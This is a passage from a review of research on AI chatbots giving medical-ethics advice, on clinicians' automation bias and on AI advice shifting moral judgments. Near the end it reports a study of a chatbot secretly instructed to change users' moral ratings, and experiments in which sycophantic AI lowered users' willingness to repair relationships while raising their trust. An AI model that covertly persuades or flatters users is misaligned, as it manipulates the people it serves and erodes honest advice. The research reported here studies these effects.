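A third study, *Can a Chatbot Be a Medical Surrogate?* (Harshe, Goodman and Agarwal, 2025), gave three cases to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Microsoft Copilot, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and compared their answers with the opinion of Goodman, an ethicist. The University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test* describes the results. The first case is about deskilling. A patient refuses robotic surgery, the standard of care, and the surgeon has lost confidence in her ability to operate without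 the robot. All five chatbots accepted conventional surgery as a legitimate option, but Goodman thought the patient should have the robotic operation or go to another hospital.

The second case was about whether to withdraw care from a patient who could not make decisions and had not appointed a surrogate. The chatbots agreed that AI alone should not decide and suggested the ethics committee or the patient's doctors. Goodman replied that only a surrogate may decide, and that the law typically requires hospitals to look for one among the patient's relatives and friends. In the third case, four chatbots rejected the idea that a chatbot could be a patient's surrogate, and the fifth changed the subject. Goodman thought a chatbot might qualify if it could convey what the patient would have wanted.

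Only the second answer is clearly a mistake, because it passes over the person with the legal authority to decide. On the other two questions, the chatbots disagreed with one ethicist, and other ethicists might have agreed with the chatbots. Developers have since released newer models than any these studies tested, so the error rates are out of date. Clinicians should still check whether an answer fits the details they typed and the law where they work.

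### Marking the reasoning

When an ethical question has several defensible answers, researchers can still check whether a model raised the important considerations. Early studies of this were small. In 2024, Balas and colleagues had six ethicists rate GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases and reported weaknesses in nuanced, context-sensitive reasoning.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *PRINCIPLISMQA*, a benchmark with 2,182 multiple-choice questions from ethics textbooks and 1,466 open-ended cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. For each open-ended case, medical experts approved a list of points that a good answer should raise, usually four or five. One case asks whether to discharge a patient or restrain him, and a good answer has to identify the conflict between his autonomy and his welfare and compare the two options. Another AI model gives full,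 half or no credit for each point. Its marks agreed with the average of three human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with one another.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 74.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7% on the open-ended cases. Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.7% and 55.6%. Hong and colleagues conclude that models do better on knowledge of ethics than on applying it. This held for most of the models they tested, but three of the four with the highest overall scores did better on the open-ended cases. The multiple-choice score is the share of correct answers and the open-ended score is the share of points raised, so a small gap between them means little.

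Hong and colleagues also report that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in open-ended cases, but in their results the weakness appears in the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions on beneficence correctly and 80% of those on autonomy. On the open-ended cases, it scored about 72% for beneficence and 71% for autonomy.

Other benchmarks are narrower. MedEthicsQA tests knowledge of medical ethics, and MedSafetyBench tests whether models recognise or refuse unsafe requests. MedEthicEval, which is in Chinese, ranges from clear violations to dilemmas with no obvious resolution.

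A model that reliably lists the right considerations could help a clinician who wants to know what a case involves. But most clinicians who type "Should we place the tube?" will also get a recommendation, and the list does not show how much each consideration counted toward it.

### What ValuePrism measures

*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a set of 50 dilemmas that tests which ethical principles a model prioritises when it has to choose. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options that favour different principles. Neither option can be better on every principle, so either choice compromises at least one. A language model drafted the cases, one physician edited and approved them, and a second physician reviewed them without seeing the first one's verdict.

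In the second version of the paper, from November 2026, 25 US physicians chose an option in each case. The team also gave each case ten times to each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, all of which now have successors. The team prompted the models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient.

The first measure is entropy, which shows how evenly a set of answers divides between two options. If a share p of the answers goes to one option, then

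entropy = –p log₂ p – (1 – p) log₂ (1 – p)

The entropy runs from 0, when every answer is the same, to 1, when the answers split evenly. If 7 of the 25 physicians would keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will and 18 would discharge him, p is 7/25, or 0.28, and the entropy is 0.514 + 0.341 = 0.855 bits. That is also the physicians' median across the 50 cases. A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0, which was the median for 11 of the 12 models.

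Chandak and colleagues checked whether the wording had produced this consistency. When they rephrased the sentences that express values without changing their meaning, three leading models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the original question was asked again. When the team removed the instruction to choose an option, about 99% of the responses still recommended one.

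However, the physicians' entropy figure measures how much 25 people disagree with one another, while a model's figure measures how much its own answers vary when it is asked repeatedly. Each physician answered only once, and a physician who answered ten times might be just as consistent as a model. It would be fairer to compare the disagreement among models with the disagreement among physicians, which requires a way to describe the values reflected in each one's answers.

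### Working out what an adviser values

ValuePrism infers a decision-maker's priorities from its choices. Each option in a case scores +1 on a principle it promotes, –1 on a principle it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's score from the first gives a difference Δ between –2 and +2 for each principle, much as MedEthEx compared two actions. The model is

logit p = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

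Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 – p). The letters A, B, N and J stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The team estimates each weight w by finding the values that best fit the decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases. The larger the weight on a principle, the more an option's advantage on that principle raises the odds that the decision-maker chooses it.

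For example, keeping the psychiatric patient in hospital promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharging him promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence and is neutral on the other two. The differences in favour of keeping him are then –2 on autonomy, +1 on beneficence, +2 on nonmaleficence and –1 on justice. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in the same order, the sum is

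0.5(–2) + 0.3(1) + 0.2(2) + 0.1(–1) = –0.4

which gives a 40% chance of keeping him. If the weight on autonomy falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the sum becomes +0.4 and the chance rises to 60%.

The team then converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, so that it can compare decision-makers:

share of principle v = exp(w_v / T) / sum of exp(w / T) over all four principles

The team set the constant T to 0.262 by testing the method on simulated decision-makers with known priorities. In the example, autonomy's share is 50% with the first set of weights and 18% with the second.

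Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. The overall priorities of these four models were further from the group's than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large closest to the group. A clinician who asked one of the four outliers about a patient's refusal of treatment would therefore be more likely to hear that other considerations outweigh the refusal.

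Clinicians would not easily detect this from the answer itself, because it would look balanced. The models' explanations mentioned, on average, 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of each case equally. They seemed to give more space to the principles that supported their recommendation, but that is normal for anyone defending a choice.

### How the second version changed the findings

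The first version of the paper had a panel of 20 physicians and made stronger claims. It said that models "achieve value calibration", named three outliers, and described most models' priorities as similar to those of reasonable physicians. The second version adds Kimi K2 to the outliers and says only that most models were no further from its particular panel of physicians than the panel's own members were. A different statistical method identified the same four outliers and several more.

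The second version also tests how much the results depend on the scores for which principles each option promotes or violates. Physicians scored the options again without seeing the original scores, and the team repeated its calculations. The order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same, but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only 2 kept the same ranking of all four. The finding that GPT-5.2 is unusually far from the physicians is therefore more reliable than any claim about how it ranks justice and beneficence.

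The physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly through US academic medical centres, so physicians elsewhere might have different priorities. The cases also state what the patient or surrogate wants, a format that would not fit the dispute between the two daughters or the option of phoning the younger one before deciding.

### Whether different models agree

Different chatbots quite often give clinicians different answers to the same dilemma. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 60 short dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research and public health. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B to answer each one yes or no, three times. Newer models have since replaced these. The team set no correct answers, so the results measure only how far the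 models agree.

Claude refused to answer one case, which left 59 to compare. Five models make ten pairs, so there were 590 comparisons, and the two models gave the same answer in 466 of them, or 79.0%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The models said yes to a little over a third of the cases, so two answers picked at random would match about 53.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

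kappa = (observed agreement – chance agreement) / (1 – chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.790 – 0.537) / (1 – 0.537), or about 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.55 moderate.

The five models gave differing answers in 27 of the 59 cases. Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest, was the only one to differ in 13 of these. It answered yes only 16.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the others. The other four still differed among themselves in 14 cases, about a quarter of the total.

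A clinician who asks only one model cannot tell which cases these are. The models seldom changed their answers when asked again, and their typical stated confidence was between 0.75 and 0.95. Getting the same answer again therefore mostly shows that the model is consistent, not that the question is settled.

AI models can give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven cases in which all five models said no, and in two of them the models gave materially different main reasons. These differences matter when a doctor has to explain the decision to a family.

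The dilemmas had a median length of only 18 words, and nobody on the team was a trained ethicist. The models might agree more if they had the details of a real case, or might find more to disagree about. They did not agree more on the cases the team had rated easy, but there were too few cases to conclude much from this.

### One model for everyone

The models in ValuePrism differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference in how much each group varied, though their data could not rule out a modest one. They therefore worry less that all models share the same values than that a hospital, or a whole profession, might rely on a single model, which they call a "deployment monoculture".

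Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma that divides physicians 18 to 7. If each patient sees a physician picked at random, about 720 will hear one recommendation and 280 the other. If every clinician asks the same model and follows its advice, all 1,000 will hear the same recommendation. Physicians would regard either recommendation as defensible, but a view that more than a quarter of them hold would disappear from practice. If the model recommends the minority view, about 720 patients will get different advice from what they would otherwise have heard.

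How far this happens depends on how many clinicians use the same model and whether they take its advice. Many plausibly do use the same model, because most physicians in the survey that EMARKETER summarised use ChatGPT. The version they use also matters, since an update could change the advice for all of them at once.

Uniform advice can also be an improvement. Two patients with the same illness and the same wishes should not get different recommendations because different doctors were on duty. Some of the variation among physicians reflects habit more than ethics. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that physicians' beliefs about treatment predict regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences do. Losing this variation would do no harm if a model's advice fitted each patient's values.

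Current evidence does not show that models reliably adapt their advice to a patient's values. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the meaning of the sentences that express values, the three leading models changed their recommendation 23% of the time. They did so far less often when the team changed only the wording, so the models do respond to values. In some of the cases where the recommendation stayed the same, the other facts may have been decisive. The team has not tested whether models can adopt a particular patient's priorities when asked.

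Doctors often discover that a case is contested when a colleague disagrees with them, which is less likely if both consult the same chatbot. If the doctor and the night nurse in the feeding-tube case each ask it and are told that the tube is wrong, they may take their agreement as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same source. If the chatbot has missed a detail, as many models did with the parents who had consented to the transfusion, both will probably miss it too. A junior doctor on the same ward may never hear anyone argue seriously for the other side.

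## Do clinicians follow AI advice when it is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, and some give up an answer they had already got right. They also turn down good advice. These experiments concern medical facts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, because researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether the advice was wrong.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias can make clinicians act on a false prompt. For example, a radiologist might call a harmless shadow suspicious because the software marked it. It can also make them overlook what the software didn't mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity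 (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result doesn't show how often AI errors mislead readers in practice.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, also plays a part. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before forming one may look mainly for reasons to keep it. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, cite a study of veterinary radiologists who agreed with an AI less often when its advice came after their own first decision, whether the advice was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore led them to reject some good advice as well as some bad advice. The order may not matter much for overall accuracy. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a trial by Everett and colleagues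 diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot in seconds. Sánchez points out that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch, and a doctor with a full waiting room may not have time for that. A heavy workload therefore probably makes automation bias worse, but none of the main trials described below varied workload.

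Clinicians follow bad advice from people too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians who distrust AI can reject its advice when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People often lose confidence in software after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still makes fewer mistakes than they do.

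In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford, fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, half with conventional resources and half with GPT-4 as well. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 may have helped the physicians so little because they asked it the wrong questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

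Researchers need two rates to capture both errors, because someone who always follows the AI will never reject good advice and someone who always ignores it will never accept bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions, then saw the answer and sources that an AI system called CORA had produced, and could change their own answer. The two rates were:

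adoption of good advice = switched to CORA's answer / all cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right = 110/171 = 64.3%

resistance to bad advice = kept own answer / all cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong = 31/48 = 64.6%

The physicians did not always follow CORA, but when it disagreed with them, they made the wrong choice about a third of the time, both when its advice was right and when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong in these disagreements. They corrected 110 mistakes and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones.

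Bad advice was more convincing when physicians thought its sources supported it. Physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. Still, clinicians can't rely on citations to reveal bad advice, since a real source can seem to support it.

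### The 2023 mammography experiment

Sánchez considers a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

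| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one five or six. Even the very experienced radiologists, as a group, got more than half wrong.

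The experiment exaggerates the danger in everyday practice, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The figures also compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap comes from radiologists losing the help of good advice rather than being misled.

A study with a more realistic error rate found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI, which was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, while 477 readings across the whole study changed from wrong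 to right. Samples that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice can greatly overstate how often it misled them.

### Physicians trained to question AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still follow its advice when it was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

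Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary resources. The team randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, it planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, scoring the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

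Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The flawed advice probably did more damage than these averages suggest. The second group received sound advice in half its cases, and if its scores on those cases did not suffer, the flawed advice lowered its scores on the other half by about twice the average gap. Physicians also chose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did. The advice could not have misled the others.

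The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it shows that the course did not prevent the problem, but not whether the course reduced it. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may be a benefit that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved unaided.

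The same group then tried to reduce the effect. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its answer. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings averaged the judgments of three language models from other families, so the warning depends on those models not making the same mistake.

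### Advice that improves decisions

Clinicians who are willing to change their minds do better when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw or asked for GPT-4's advice and could then revise their answer.

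The first question was what to do next. Before they saw the advice, only 12% of physicians chose the right answer, full-dose aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week.

The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see either a white man or a Black woman in the role, to check whether the advice would worsen any racial or gender bias. Scores across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. Both groups gained about 18 points, so the advice didn't widen the gap between them.

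The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the gain could come from thinking about the case twice. It also used a single case, and GPT-4 worked from a text that described a subtle abnormality in the heart tracing that some physicians had missed on the image. But the gain on the first question was large, and the physicians were clearly willing to change their first answers.

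The physicians' openness to the advice would have helped less with a different version of the model. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Most physicians had made the same mistake, so the advice would have confirmed it. Because the trial didn't deliberately include errors in the AI's advice, it can't show whether these physicians would have noticed one.

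### Showing pharmacists how sure the AI is

Lester and colleagues tested whether clinicians resist bad advice better when they can see the AI's uncertainty. Thirty US pharmacists completed the trial. They compared photographs of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the prescribed drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it.

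Half the pharmacists used a "black-box" AI, which showed only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The others also saw a chart of 50 predictions from the same model. A tall green peak meant that the predictions agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant that the AI was unsure. The model is normally about 98% accurate, but the researchers included extra mistakes so that its advice was right only 79% of the time. The pharmacists' correct decisions were:

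| Situation | No AI | Black-box AI | AI showing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

False alarms most clearly worsened pharmacists' decisions. Pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles without AI, but only 81.2% when a black-box AI wrongly flagged them. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised the lower figure by about five percentage points.

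Lester and colleagues also conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from approving the wrong drug, the more dangerous mistake. The evidence for this is weak, because each pharmacist saw only two bottles of this kind and each group made only 30 such decisions. The reported rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions.

The chart may also have made pharmacists more cautious. Those who saw it rejected more wrongly filled bottles than the black-box group, but also more correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because they rejected fewer of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had wrongly flagged. Across all the tasks, pharmacists with the black-box AI were right slightly more often (94.2%) than those who saw the chart (93.1%). Both groups did better than pharmacists without AI (91.3%), but that comparison is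 less well controlled because the tasks without AI used different photographs. Lester and colleagues prefer the version with the chart despite its slightly lower accuracy, because an unnecessary second check does much less harm than giving a patient the wrong medicine.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tracked the pharmacists' eyes in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. The pharmacists looked first at the AI's summary in about 42% of the checks they did with AI. Even so, those with the black-box AI looked at the photograph of the filled bottle about as many times as they did without AI. When the advice was wrong, they typically looked at the photograph for longer, 1.30 seconds against 0.81. Many seem to have noticed that something was wrong, and some then followed the AI anyway. Telling clinicians to check the evidence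 may therefore not be enough.

### Whether experience protects

Wrong advice worsened some judgments in every experiment here that included it, but the results differ on whether it affects experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. On the wrongly marked scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

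The mammography experts, by contrast, misread more than half of the images that the AI had labelled wrongly. Each aneurysm group had only three readers, so the perfect resistance to wrong advice might not hold in a larger sample. The mammography study also gave readers more reason to trust the AI, because its first ten suggestions were correct.

MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Primary care clinicians were not misled by wrong advice, and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction with no explanation. But bad advice drew the 46 physicians who used CORA away from right answers about a third of the time, even though almost all of them were qualified specialists. Expertise seems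 to protect clinicians most when they can quickly see for themselves that the AI is wrong.

Students have less clinical experience to rely on. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), students with the weakest initial diagnoses gained most from AI, but students did not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The people AI could help most may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

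Doctors in specialist training face a similar risk. Redacción Médica's *El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico* (2026), a Spanish news report from September, covers a study of how handing complex tasks to generative AI makes doctors more vulnerable when the models fail. According to the headline, automation bias reduces residents' diagnostic ability. The headline calls this danger deskilling, but only testing residents without AI could show a lasting loss of skill.

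### Questions with a known answer

Each of these experiments had an answer key, so the researchers could identify the wrong advice and count how often clinicians accepted or resisted it. Goh and colleagues took their key from clinical guidelines, and Lester and colleagues compared each bottle with a photograph of the right drug.

The same method would work for ethics cases on which qualified people agree. Researchers could take the case of the parents who have already consented to their child's transfusion, give doctors advice to override the parents' refusal, and count how many point out that there was no refusal. The method would not work for the feeding-tube dispute as it stands, because there is no agreed answer. If the doctor changed her mind after reading a chatbot's recommendation, researchers could not tell whether the advice had corrected or misled her.

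## Does AI advice change people's moral judgments?

In experiments, people often change their answer to a moral dilemma after reading an AI's advice, and in several experiments the AI's advice influenced them about as much as a person's did. But most participants were members of the public recruited online, and most dilemmas were very unlike those that arise in hospitals. No published experiment appears to have given clinicians AI advice on an ethical dilemma and measured whether their judgment changed.

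### Runaway trolleys

The best-known early experiment is in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researchers asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of them, along with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

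In both versions, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice had favoured it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. The label made little difference. Most participants (80%) said they would have given the same answer without the advice, but this can't have been true of all of them. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have started with similar views, yet the answers participants thought they would have given unaided differed according to the advice they had read. Many seem to have mistaken the advice for their own opinion.

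The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much each kind of advice changed people's judgments. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skimmed the advice were probably less affected by it, so the effect across all recruits would have been smaller.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared people who received advice with people who did not. Of 111 Japanese adults who answered without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger off the bridge. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions after reading advice written by GPT-4 but labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed answers about diverting the trolley but had no significant effect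 on answers about pushing the stranger. Ikeda's explanation is that a strong emotional reaction, such as horror at pushing someone to their death, makes a judgment harder to shift.

That doesn't fit the earlier bridge result or a newer one. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a language model argued against the judgments that younger and older adults had made. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch version and 37% on the bridge version, which was not a statistically significant difference. No group heard counterarguments from a person, so it is unclear how many of the reversals were due to the AI.

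### Effects that last two weeks

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice has a lasting effect on people's moral judgments. They built two advisers from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other argued from overall consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the advisers and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

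In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm overall, so rules and consequences point in different directions. In the other ten, a similar act would bring too little benefit to justify it, so both count against the act. A method called process dissociation turns the answers into two scores:

consequence score U = (share of harmful acts rejected when they bring too little benefit) – (share rejected when they do more good than harm)

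rule score D = (share rejected when they do more good than harm) / (1 – U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts with too little benefit and six of the ten that do more good than harm. Then U is 0.9 – 0.6 = 0.3, and D is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. If the person later rejects only three of the acts that do more good than harm, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75. D can't be calculated for anyone with a U of 1, because the formula would divide by zero.

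Each adviser shifted people's judgments towards its own moral theory. Right after the conversations, the group with the rule-based adviser scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the group with the consequence-based adviser, which scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on consequences. Two weeks later these gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in rule scores had closed by about two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers.

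A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without AI, and the results were similar. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including legalising euthanasia and physician-assisted dying. The rule-based adviser raised people's rule scores, and higher rule scores went with less support for assisted dying, although the conversations had covered only individual dilemmas. The evidence that the adviser affected policy views is indirect, because it comes from a statistical model that traces the adviser's effect through the rule score, not from a direct comparison of the groups' ratings.

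These advisers were told to defend a single moral theory, unlike the chatbots clinicians normally use, but ordinary chatbots can also lean one way. Four of the twelve leading models that gave advice on medical dilemmas put far less weight on autonomy than a panel of US physicians did. If repeated conversations can shift people's views on rules and consequences, clinicians who consult one of those models every week might also come to give a patient's refusal less weight. That would change their values but not necessarily erode their moral skill, because a doctor can reason well or badly from either set of values.

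### Everyday wrongs and quarrels

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used cases closer to ordinary life, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if below 5.

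When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that last figure comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed at about 5.4.

High ratings tend to fall and low ratings to rise when measured again, even without intervention, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The team reports that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The neutral conversations are a weaker check than they seem because their average rating started near the middle of the scale and was less likely to drift. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence. But people can like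 a chatbot even when they notice that it is trying to persuade them.

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again than people who talked to a less flattering one. The flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A doctor who complains to a chatbot that a patient's elder daughter is demanding a feeding tube might get a similar answer and be less inclined to phone her.

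### Who gets the kidney

A few experiments have given medical dilemmas to people outside medicine. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) reports three online studies, run at Duke University, in which members of the public chose which of two patients should get a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more children or other young dependants. The researchers told some participants that an AI had worked out what they cared about most, but there was no AI and the feedback was random.

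The evidence that the feedback changed people's choices was weak. In the first study, 91 people made the same ten choices before and after receiving the feedback. It had no detectable effect, perhaps because they had already settled on a way of deciding. In the second study, the feedback came before any choices. When the "AI" told people that they cared more about life expectancy, they chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% in a group without feedback, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Telling people that they cared more about dependants had no clear effect.

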